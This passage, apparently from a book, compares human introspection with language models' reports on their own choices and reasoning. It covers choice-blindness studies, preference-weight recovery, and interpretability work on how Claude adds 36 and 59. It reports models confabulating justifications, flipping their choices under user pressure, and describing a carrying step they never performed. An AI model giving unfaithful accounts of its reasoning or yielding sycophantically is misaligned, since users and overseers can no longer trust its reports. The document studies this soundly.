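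### Asking at a better time, or in a better way

In all these experiments, the researchers asked for reasons after the choice. In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the timing matters a great deal. People who say what they are thinking while they work on a task report what is in their minds. If they are asked only later why they did it, they may have forgotten those thoughts and will infer an answer instead. Newell and Shanks likewise want researchers to ask during the decision or as soon as possible after it, provided that asking does not interfere with it. Nisbett and Wilson had left room for this objection. They wrote that their studies did not show that people could never be accurate, and that researchers might get better answers by interrupting a process as it happened or by coaching people to observe themselves. They thought such procedures had little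 to do with ordinary life, but the officer could practically dictate a few notes while he reads the baker's papers.

Coaching seems to help people notice the swap. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an expert guided participants in describing how they had chosen. With this guidance, participants detected the swap in 80 per cent of cases. Petitmengin and colleagues put the figure for the original experiment at about 20 per cent. They agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but conclude that people can become aware of it if someone guides their attention in the right way.

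Their result shows that a careful interview can draw out more of what a person knows about a recent choice than a casual question does. It is less clear that the interview gave participants access to their reasons. Someone who has just described how she chose a face will probably remember that face better, and so notice sooner that she is holding the wrong one. To find out whether the reasons she gave were accurate, a researcher would need independent evidence of what produced the choice.

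Asking people for reasons before they decide has a different drawback, because it can change what they decide. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed five posters to 43 female students. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, which most students liked. The other three were humorous, two of them captioned photographs of cats. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then chose a poster to take home while the experimenter was out of the room.

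Of the 21 students who had not analysed their reasons, 20 took a painting. Of the 22 who had, 14 took a painting and eight took a humorous poster. The researchers telephoned the students about three and a half weeks later and asked, among other things, whether they had hung the poster up, how much they liked it and how much they would sell it for. The students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

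Wilson and colleagues suggest that people asked for reasons give the ones that are easiest to put into words. Someone may like a Monet on sight without knowing why. Asked to explain, she says what comes easily, such as that a haystack is a dull subject, and for a while she adopts the opinion that those reasons imply. Weeks later the dull subject no longer seems important, her old taste returns, and the cat poster she chose instead begins to annoy her. The experiment was small, and only one student in the comparison group chose a humorous poster, so it is weak evidence about who regretted which choice. But the two groups differed greatly in which posters they took home, and writing half a page about each poster was enough to produce that difference.

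A bank that requires written reasons for every refusal may therefore change which applications it refuses. The officer might drop a sound suspicion because he can't put it into words, or refuse because of a flaw that is easy to describe but hardly matters. He might also drop a prejudice that he would be ashamed to write down, which would be a good reason for the rule. Experience probably limits the effect. In an earlier study by Wilson and other colleagues, thinking about reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of those who knew a lot. An officer with twenty years' experience is presumably less swayed by his own explanations than a trainee is.

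### The swap on fifty annotators

Companies that build language models pay annotators to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, then train the models to produce the kind of answer that annotators pick. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators would notice if someone swapped their choice for the answer they had rejected. Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI-written answers. After a participant had chosen, the screen sometimes showed one answer alone, labeled as the participant's choice, and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the answer shown was the rejected one.

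The participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. According to the answer one participant chose, people had associated the devil with the planet Venus, a bright "star" in the morning sky. According to the answer swapped in for it, Lucifer *is* a planet, the brightest object in the sky apart from the sun and moon. The participant praised the second answer as specific and accurate, and cited the part about brightness.

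Not all of the 91 per cent who did not object were doing this. Wu had several language models sort the justifications by which answer they described, then checked the results.

| What the justification contained | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong answer | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Details from the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
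| General praise that would fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

In about a fifth of the cases, participants clearly confabulated, finding merits in an answer they had rejected. In more than a third, they defended the answer they had really chosen while the screen showed the other one. Wu thinks they remembered their choice without consciously noticing the swap. Some may simply have typed the reason they already had in mind without reading the screen again. Wu also mentions research on pupil size which suggests that some people who don't report a swap have still registered it at some level. The distinction hardly matters for a company that collects annotators' choices, since an uncorrected wrong choice goes into the training data either way.

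Most of these participants probably did not care much which answer was better. Their choices matched those already recorded for the same pairs only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Like the people comparing identical stockings, many of them had few reasons to report.

### What a language model does when it notices

Wu then tried a similar trick on fifteen language models from eight companies, all from 2025 or earlier. Each model chose one answer from each of 200 pairs and gave its reasons. The next message congratulated it on choosing the answer it had rejected and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting the false choice at most 1.5 per cent of the time. The other six accepted it 4 to 33 per cent of the time.

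Most of the models look far more self-aware than the annotators on these figures, but they had a much easier task. A language model computes likely next words from the text it receives, and on the second turn of a conversation that text includes everything so far. The model's input therefore contained the contradiction: it included the question, both answers, the model's own statement that it had chosen B, its paragraph on the merits of B, and a message thanking it for choosing A. An annotator who had both answers on her screen, and a note in her own handwriting recording that she had chosen B and why, would very probably notice the contradiction too.

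Wu ran a second version of the experiment to find out what the models relied on. The first reply now contained only the letter of the chosen answer, without reasons. Four of the fifteen models became significantly worse at noticing false choices. DeepSeek-R1 worsened the most, going from accepting 1.5 per cent of them to accepting 51.7 per cent. Six models stayed nearly perfect, and one showed the opposite pattern. Wu infers that some models had been matching the new message against the wording of their earlier reply, while others went back to the two answers.

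The models that failed could have caught the error by comparing two letters, because the letter B was still in the conversation and the new message named A. It seems that these models were likely to correct the error when the input included a paragraph of argument, but often not when it included only a single letter. A person who remembers choosing B can normally object to being told that she chose A, even if she has forgotten her arguments for B.

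A model can also correct the user without remembering its choice, by comparing the two answers again. It will usually reach the same verdict, because the same weights process much the same text. The annotators could not do this because the screen showed only one answer, so the few who objected had to remember which one they had picked. The 9 per cent figure therefore measures how often people both remembered a choice and spoke up about it, whereas the models' near-perfect scores measure how reliably they use a written record. A fairer comparison would show people the transcript or delete the model's first reply.

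Neither result shows that the stated reasons were right. An annotator can know which answer she chose and be mistaken about why. Similarly, a model's insistence that it chose B does not show that the merits it listed made the network produce "B" rather than "A". One exchange with DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model, shows how unreliable those lists can be. It first said it chose an answer because that answer steered the conversation towards practical steps, and dismissed the other as vague and repetitive. When told that it had preferred the other one, it agreed, praised that answer as clear and focused, and complained that its original choice had introduced a confusing tangent. An annotator who praises an answer she rejected is doing much the same thing, fitting her justification to what she was last told.

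Wu also correctly told the models what they had chosen, then said that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the thirteen models for which this test worked as planned, the typical model gave up its choice 91 per cent of the time. Models that had firmly corrected a false statement about their own choice abandoned the same choice as soon as the user expressed a preference. Wu did not put the annotators under the same pressure, so we don't know how they would have responded. If a bank clerk asks such a model to assess the baker and adds that she looks like a bad risk, the model's agreement does not amount to a second opinion.

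## Reported and actual reasons for choosing a home, in people and in language models

Most decisions are between things that differ, such as flats, schools or loan applicants, unlike the choice among identical stockings. To test how well people know what mattered to them in such a decision, researchers need evidence other than people's own reports. One way to get it is to watch someone make many choices, estimate how much each feature affected the choices, and compare the estimates with what the person says. This method doesn't require looking inside a brain or a neural network, so researchers have used it on language models as well as people.

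### Recovering weights from choices

Suppose Maria is looking for a flat and cares about three attributes: size, the kitchen and quiet. A researcher scores each flat on each attribute from 0, the worst on offer, to 1, the best. Maria gives each attribute a weight, a number for how much it matters to her. To find a flat's value to her, she multiplies each score by the attribute's weight and adds the results.

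| | Size | Kitchen | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Flat B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Weights Maria uses | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Weights Maria reports | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Flat A is worth (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.95 to her, and flat B is worth 0.86. She will probably take A, but people are not perfectly consistent, so the researcher's model gives only a probability:

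P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵏᵈ).

Here d is the difference in value, 0.09, and k measures how strictly Maria follows it. If k is 10, she chooses A about 71 per cent of the time.

The researcher cannot see the weights. If Maria takes A, he learns only that its extra space probably outweighed B's better kitchen and quieter street. Many sets of weights would explain this choice, including one in which only size matters. If she later rejects a slightly larger flat on a noisy road, a weight of zero for quiet becomes unlikely. After many such choices, a computer can search for the weights that make the whole series most probable.

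The researcher then asks Maria how much each attribute mattered, and her answers are in the last row. To correlate them with the weights she used, he finds how far each weight lies from the average of its row. The weights she used average 0.5, and their distances from it are 0.4, −0.4 and 0. The weights she reported average 0.6, and their distances are 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2. He multiplies the distances in pairs and adds the products to get 0.16. He then divides this by the square root of 0.32 × 0.14, the two sums of squared distances, which gives a correlation of about 0.76.

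Maria's report shows some self-knowledge, since she knows that the kitchen hardly counted, but she overestimates how much quiet affected her choice. If she had used the weights she reported, flat A would have scored 0.97 and flat B 1.15, and she would have taken flat B.

### Choosing homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 Americans. Of these, 723 made choices and the other 421 tried to work out how someone else had chosen. Each chooser made 100 choices between two options with nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, which differed in attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third they were real films, which differed in plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had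 picked. The researchers told the choosers to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say they would ask about it later.

People do not always add up all the attributes as Maria did. Some go by a single attribute. Others treat everything they care about as equally important, or consider only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Morris and colleagues fitted six methods to each person's choices and found that only 40 per cent of people used the full weighted sum. Earlier researchers had assumed that everybody did, which probably made people look less self-aware than they were. The team tested their procedure on simulated choosers whose weights they knew, and it recovered those weights almost perfectly.

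The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes relied on one attribute, so they could get a correlation close to 1 just by naming it. Excluding people who relied on one attribute lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

These results surprised specialists. The team described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists who had not heard of them and asked them to predict the results. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, at 0.32.

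The decision scientists correctly predicted how many people would describe their decision method entirely correctly. They expected 36 per cent, and 35 and 36 per cent did so in the two studies of homes. For films the figure was 47 per cent. About one in six would have done so by guessing. So people knew much better which attributes had counted than how they had combined them. The attributes that counted are close to a person's reasons, whereas the way she combined them is part of the mechanism.

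Accuracy also varied widely, from people who described their weights almost perfectly to people who did worse than chance. Part of this variation is noise, since each person's correlation is based on only nine attributes. The researchers measured reasoning ability, attention, experience with similar choices and how much insight people thought they had into themselves, but none of these reliably predicted who would be accurate. A bank manager therefore cannot assume that an officer who considers himself reflective will explain his decisions better than his colleagues explain theirs.

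### What an observer can work out

By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, a correlation of 0.80 is not by itself evidence of self-knowledge, because an outsider's guesses might be just as accurate. For example, anyone can guess that people prefer a large home to a small one.

Morris and colleagues matched each of the 421 observers with someone who had already chosen homes or films. The observer went through the same 100 pairs, saw which option that person had chosen, and answered the same questions on their behalf. Observers earned a bonus for accuracy, but the original choosers had not.

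The observers' correlations were still lower than the choosers', on average by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts them at about 0.63 and 0.32. Choosers were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely than observers to describe the decision method correctly. In the crisis-centre experiment, by contrast, observers did about as well as the readers.

The choosers evidently knew something the observers did not, but they may have learned it without observing their own minds. Morris and colleagues illustrate the difference with a song in your head, which you might hear directly or infer from your humming. A chooser might remember previous house hunts, or know that, like many people in Manhattan, she gives up space for location. If such background knowledge explained the gap, observers who resembled the chooser in age, race and so on should have done better than other observers, and people with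 more experience of choosing homes should have been more accurate about themselves. Neither was true. This evidence is indirect, and the researchers suggest a stricter test. An experimenter would change how people choose in a way those people could not predict, for example with a subtle visual cue, and then see whether their reports changed too.

A simpler possibility is that many people adopted a rule early on, such as "take the bigger one unless it is noisy", and remembered it. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people can have this kind of advantage over outside observers. A loan officer who remembers his rule can tell his manager something useful, whether or not remembering it counts as introspection.

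The observers' scores for homes are also fairly high. A manager who read a hundred of the officer's decisions could work out much of what he would tell her. A fitted model would probably do better than either the manager or the officer. His own account is most valuable when there are too few decisions to learn from, but then there are also too few for this method to check it.

### Parents choosing schools

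People reported their reasons less accurately when a similar method was used to study school choice. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked Americans to choose 14 times among three imaginary high schools, which differed on seven attributes such as graduation rate and average test score. Participants then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. Across four studies, the average correlation between these stated weights and the weights estimated from their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Parents of teenagers did no better than a mixed group of parents and non-parents. The correlation was lowest in the study where participants could also see an overall grade for each school, which the researchers had thought might help.

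These figures understate self-knowledge, because 14 choices are too few to recover anyone's weights exactly. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated choosers who followed the stated weights perfectly, the simulated choosers scored only 0.77 to 0.79. The human participants still scored well below that, with 0.52 in the first study.

The two teams also made different comparisons. Morris and colleagues compared the nine weights of one person with each other, so someone did well by knowing that size had counted for more than the kitchen. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on one attribute at a time, so participants did well only if those who claimed to give graduation rates an unusually large weight really did so. People can know the order of their own priorities and still misjudge how those priorities compare with other people's. Cash and Oppenheimer also assumed that everybody added up all the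 attributes, but the later study found that most people did not.

They also found that in 16 to 21 per cent of decisions, the weights people stated pointed to a different school from the weights estimated from their choices. Some of these mismatches are estimation error, but the share is considerable for a parent who tells a school adviser what matters and expects a suitable recommendation.

### Giving a language model preferences it could not guess

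A language model will readily list what it would look for in a flat. The list will be plausible whether or not anything on it affects the model's own choices, because the model's training text contains many descriptions of what people want. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by giving models preferences that nobody could guess.

The researchers worked with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They made up 100 choosers, many of them famous characters, and assigned each one a type of purchase. Macbeth, for example, was always looking for a condo. Each purchase had five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings. They used these weights to work out 50 choices for each character,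 then trained the models further on the resulting 5,000 examples, which included the options and the choice but not the weights.

The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices for each character and estimated its weights from those choices. The estimated weights closely matched the assigned ones, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. The researchers also asked the models to consider a choice as Macbeth and report only how heavily they weighed each attribute. They did this in separate conversations so that the models could not infer the weights from their own earlier choices.

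The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. As a check, the team asked the same questions of the original models, which lacked the extra training. Their answers correlated with the trained models' weights at 0.10 and −0.01. The original models had the same general knowledge about condos and Macbeth, so if the trained models had been giving stock answers, the original models' correlations would have been about as high. The near-zero correlations also show that the trained models were not just describing old preferences that had survived the training.

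Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models in self-report by showing them the correct weights for 50 characters. They tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. In a final experiment, the models chose for 100 new characters they had not been specially trained on, so their choices reflected what they already assumed about the characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training in self-report also improved accuracy here, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

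This last result is encouraging because companies want to know about preferences that nobody installed on purpose. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the earlier results, because only random weights exclude the possibility that the model improved just by learning to express sensible guesses better on a scale from −100 to 100. With ordinary preferences, a sensible guess about what Valjean would want may well be right.

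### Accurate reports that do not depend on the preference

Plunkett and colleagues call their questions "introspection prompts" but leave open whether the models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices might have separately taught a model to choose small condos and to describe Macbeth as someone who likes them. The description would then be correct without depending on whatever produces the choices.

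Two members of the team, Morris and Plunkett (2025), gave this problem its name in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Bypassing can happen in people too. A trainee loan officer who memorises the bank's manual may learn both to weigh debts heavily and to say that he does. His reports are accurate as long as he follows the manual. If he gradually comes to rely on whether an applicant seems confident, he may still say that he weighs debts heavily. Morris and Plunkett give the example of someone who has read that people commonly judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and correctly assumes that she does too, though she has never noticed herself doing it. They argue that stored self-descriptions are likely to fail in unfamiliar situations, where reliable reports would be most valuable.

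Training models to report on themselves may even encourage bypassing, where the reports do not depend on the internal states they describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models that learned to report signals inside their own networks, such as the activity of particular units. After ordinary training on correct answers, the reports matched the signals as they naturally occurred, but mostly did not change to match when the researchers altered the signals directly. Including such alterations in the training removed most of the problem. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models only on correct answers, so the rise from about 0.5 to about 0.75 does not show that the reports came to depend more on the preferences.

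Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the input, but note the same possibility of stored self-knowledge. They found weaker support for other claims of introspection in language models. In one experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to activity inside a model, and the model learned from examples to predict the groups. Singh and colleagues applied the observer test by training a simple classifier using only the words of each sentence. It did as well as the model, so the model's success does not show introspection.

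In another experiment, by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, models could sometimes detect when a researcher had altered their internal activity to suggest a concept. Singh and colleagues tried this on open models and added a case in which they left the internal activity alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. The models that could detect alterations at all often mistook this for an alteration. They seem to have detected something odd without being able to identify its source.

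### Newer models, and a look inside them

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with random preferences on five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. All five learned to follow the assigned preferences in their choices, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest showed signs of reporting those preferences. For two of the smaller models, the correlations for reports were clearly negative, meaning that they tended to report the opposite of what they did, and nobody has explained why.

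With better training settings, the largest model eventually gave accurate reports without being trained to, but only long after it had learned to choose. After 1,000 training steps, its choices matched the assigned preferences at 0.82, while its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. A company that tested only the choices would have found a fairly small improvement between the two versions and missed the much larger improvement in the reports.

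Google's Gemma 4 gave a similar result. In 15 training runs, some with a small model and some with a 31-billion-weight model, only the large model ever combined accurate choices with accurate reports. In every other run that produced accurate choices, the correlation for reports was 0.3 or less. The course of training differed, though, because Gemma's reports either improved along with its choices or did not improve at all.

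Atkinson and colleagues could also investigate bypassing more directly, because these models' weights are public. They compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair had learned the same new character's preferences from the same data, but only one reported them accurately. They estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 would mean identical patterns. They then switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover a given share of the effect.

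The results suggest that the accurate models drew on the same stored preferences to choose and to report, since there would be little reason to expect this much overlap if training had simply added a separate habit of self-description. But the method works only for groups, not for single models. The scores of accurate and inaccurate models overlap, and when the team compared 100 characters within one model, similarity predicted accuracy only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.2. An accurate model with a low score might be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but do not come from the process they describe.

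Where a model stores its preferences also seems to affect whether it can report them. The accurate version of the largest Qwen3 model stored its new preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for later layers to use. Their idea is supported by a medium-sized Qwen3 model that had failed to report its preferences but did markedly better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. If they are right, some models cannot report the preferences they act on because of where training stored them.

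### Comparing people with models

Plunkett and colleagues point out that their models' scores after training in self-report are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people. The main figures are these:

| Who reported | Reported against estimated weights | An outsider's answers against the same weights |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing homes (first study) | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| People choosing films | 0.57 | 0.32 |
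| GPT-4o | 0.54, or 0.74 after training in self-report | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50, or 0.75 after training in self-report | −0.01 |

In the first column of results, the researchers calculated a correlation for each person and then averaged them, but for the GPT models they put all 500 attributes into one calculation, so the figures are not quite comparable. When Morris and colleagues analysed everyone's weights together, the correlations for people were 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films. By that measure, GPT-4o was about as accurate as people choosing films even before it had any training in self-report.

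The outsiders' figures differ even more. The human observers had seen 100 choices, but the original GPT models were much weaker competitors because they had seen none. An observer who had seen the 50 choices that GPT-4o made for each character could have estimated its weights more accurately than it reported them, since the researchers measured the weights from those choices. A fairer test would give two models the same information about one model's behaviour. Felix Binder and colleagues ran such a test in 2024, and Singh and colleagues recount that a model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. But the first model could have succeeded by privately working out its answer and then describing it. Atkinson and colleagues also cite a study in which a model's apparent advantage in reporting its own judgements about language was mostly explained by how similar the models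 were.

The people and the models also acquired their preferences differently. People described their own tastes after a session of 100 choices, which they could partly remember. The models described preferences that researchers had assigned to fictional characters, and had no record of any choice to consult. To match the tasks, researchers would have to give people random tastes by rewarding them for thousands of choices, wait until they had forgotten the session, and then ask about those tastes. The people also had no training in reporting their preferences. Guided interviews helped people notice swapped photographs, so practice with correct answers might improve their reports too.

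### Hunches, embarrassing motives and serious decisions

Everyone in these studies chose from a table that listed the attributes. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it harder to recognise an influence that nobody has written down for them. The comparison also leaves out anything that is not in the table. If sunshine made a participant a little less demanding about kitchens, neither the estimated weights nor the reported ones would include the weather, and the correlation could still be high. The researchers made people wait seven seconds before each choice, which discourages snap judgements. The method is therefore a poor guide to reactions such as a loan officer's bad feeling about a baker he has just met.

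Outside such tables, researchers also have to decide how to measure each attribute. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed records of 1,396 people who said how much they cared about seven qualities in AI systems' answers and then rated answers. People who cared about a quality gave higher ratings to answers from models that other users considered strong on it. But they did not favour answers that scored higher on measures of that quality calculated from the text. A researcher who ran only the second analysis might have concluded that people did not know what they valued, when the text-based measures may have been inaccurate.

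We also learn little from these studies about motives people prefer to hide, because wanting a big kitchen is not embarrassing. Morris and colleagues expect reports to be less accurate when social biases are involved, because people may avoid learning about their biases or refuse to admit them. A bank could still apply the method to its loan officer by giving him a hundred invented applications that varied in neighbourhood, income and debts, then estimating from his decisions how much weight he gave to the neighbourhood, whatever he said about it. If he guessed the purpose, however, he might choose more fairly than he does at work.

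In medicine, the weights people state can differ greatly from the weights estimated from their choices. *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* reports that among lung cancer patients in Belgium and Italy, five-year survival accounted for 59 to 63 per cent of the weight when researchers estimated it from choices between treatments, but 31 to 33 per cent when patients ranked the attributes directly. *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy* reports an even larger gap among doctors. They rated seven considerations about equally, giving safety for the fetus 16 per cent of the total and their own experience with the medicine 14 per cent. When they chose between hypothetical cases, safety for the fetus received 71 per cent of the weight and their experience 1 per cent.

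The doctors may not have been badly mistaken about themselves. Someone who rates considerations one at a time can call them all important, but choosing forces her to give something up. How much a consideration affects a choice also depends on how much the options differ. If every flat on the market were nearly the same size, size would hardly affect Maria's choice. A doctor who gives safety and experience equal ratings may be thinking of the medicines she usually prescribes, which are all fairly safe, while the researchers' cases included much greater differences in risk. Even so, a patient who relied on the ratings would expect her doctor's past experience with a medicine to matter nearly as much as its safety, and the doctor's choices suggest that it would hardly matter.

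## How a language model adds 36 and 59, and how it says it does

A long series of choices can show how much an attribute counted, but not the steps by which a brain or a network turned it into a decision. To check a report of those steps, researchers have to look at the mechanism. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They then asked the model how it had got the answer.

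### Two paths to 95

At school, most people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding the ones first (6 + 9 = 15), writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Nobody programmed Claude to do this, or anything else with numbers. It learned by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, some of which contained sums. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) considers two obvious explanations for how Claude adds, that it memorised the answer to every sum it met or that it learned the school method.

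The researchers found that the model runs two calculations side by side. One estimates the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a result near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using a small memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Each calculation adds support to the answers that fit its own result, and 95 fits both.

This works because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and the estimate of 92 is closer to 95 than to any other such number. If the network chose the nearest candidate, the estimate could be fairly rough, since anything from 91 to 99 would give 95. An estimate of 89 would give 85. A child who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so a teacher who saw only the wrong answer could not tell which method had produced it.

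The researchers found nothing that corresponds to carrying in the paths they traced. Claude uses its estimate of the sum's size to arrive at 95 rather than 85, where the school method uses the carried 1.

### How the researchers found the paths

A single unit in a language model often seems to react to several unrelated things, so the team trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the first. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the companion paper on methods, describes how. The network made to imitate parts of Claude has 30 million "features", artificial units of which only a few are active at a time. Many of them react to something a person can recognise, such as a rhyme or an American state.

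To see what a feature does in arithmetic, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and marked on a 100-by-100 grid where the feature was active. A feature that is active whenever the second number ends in 9 appears as ten evenly spaced stripes, and one that is active for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band. The look-up feature for 6 and 9 is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which is true of 200 of the sums, so it appears as a regular pattern of dots.

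They then worked backwards from the answer, calculating how much each active feature had contributed to "95", then what had contributed to those features, and so on until they reached the two numbers in the question. After discarding weak contributions and grouping similar features by hand, they had a diagram showing the two paths.

The diagram is a post-hoc explanation, and it describes the replacement network, which imitates Claude imperfectly. The team therefore tested such diagrams by interfering with Claude itself. For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the diagram for this sentence showed an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the activity that stood for Texas and put in the activity for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The activity for Texas was therefore helping to produce the answer. The diagram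 also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was inferring the answer in two steps and using a shortcut at the same time.

The researchers tested their understanding of the look-up feature for 6 and 9 on academic references, where it was also active. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the year before its first volume was 1959, so a reader could work out the date by adding 36 to 1959, whose last digits are again 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers that both end in 9, the year that Claude predicted changed from 1995 to 1998. Since 9 + 9 is 18, the last digit changed as it should have if they had understood the feature correctly, and it is hard to see why it would have done so otherwise.

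Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gave them satisfying insight like this into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published cases that had worked, and think that even there they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. A language model constantly selects which earlier words to draw on, but the method treats these selections as given, so its diagrams don't explain them. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of only tens of words.

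### The model's account of its own sum

In a separate exchange, the researchers asked Claude for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked briefly how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the calculation again in this longer exchange, in case the different wording had changed Claude's method, and found the same features as before. Claude's explanation was therefore not faithful. It correctly said that the 6 and the 9 had been added separately, but it described a carrying step that had not happened and left out the estimate of the sum's size.

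Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, which nearly always use the school method. That text didn't describe how a network like Claude adds, so Claude had to develop its own method while being trained to predict answers correctly. Nothing in this process would have connected the explanation to the method. Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their choices in a similar way, by drawing on common beliefs about what would plausibly lead to them. The language models in the previous section did better at reporting their preference weights, but they too may have learned to choose and to describe their choices separately.

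Claude's reply can be read more charitably as a justification of its answer. A teacher who asks a pupil "how did you get that?" usually wants to see working that shows the answer is right. Claude's reply provides working that anyone can use to confirm that the answer is 95, and it is wrong only as a description of how Claude got the answer.

For two-digit sums the difference hardly matters, because anyone can check the answer. It does matter to someone who uses Claude's explanation to predict what it will do next. The school method works for numbers of any length, so a person who believes Claude uses it might expect Claude to add two ten-digit numbers just as reliably. The method the researchers found doesn't extend this way. It combines an estimate with a last digit, which only works if the estimate is within 5 of the true sum, and an estimate that close to a sum in the billions is no longer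 rough.

This evidence comes from one sum and one short conversation with a model that was two years old by late 2026. Lindsey and colleagues did not measure how often models describe their arithmetic wrongly, which would have been difficult because someone has to trace the calculation in each case first.

### What people can say about mental arithmetic

Many people would work out 36 + 59 in their heads by adding 60 and taking away 1. They can normally describe this method because they had 96 in mind for a moment. If asked how they know that 6 and 9 make 15, they will probably say that they just know. Their brains must have done something to produce the 15, but they were not aware of it, so they cannot report it.

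Claude produced 95 in one word, with no intermediate result in the conversation, so its answer is more like her 15 than her 96. The fairest comparison is therefore with what people say about sums they solve at once. An adult can say "I just know" about such a sum, which is accurate but incomplete, whereas Claude described steps it had not taken.

Children also sometimes report a method they did not use. In 1998 the psychologists Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave German second-graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, which can be solved without calculation by noticing that the fives cancel. Some children answered within about four seconds, too fast for a child that age to add and then subtract, but told the experimenter they had done so. Most of the children used the shortcut before they reported using it. The children who misreported their method apparently described the one taught in school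 because it was the explanation they had ready.

Adults' reports of how they do simple sums also depend on how a researcher asks. Elizabeth Kirk and Mark Ashcraft found in 2001 that people whose instructions suggested that adults usually remember the answers reported remembering far more often than people whose instructions suggested that adults usually work them out. At least some of these reports must have reflected the instructions more than the arithmetic. People do have the advantage of being able to report the parts of a calculation they are aware of, and a longer sum has more such parts.

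### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude explained its addition after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Each written word becomes part of the input for the next, so the written steps can be part of how the model reaches its answer. A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" and then uses that line to fill in the tens has actually carried the 1.

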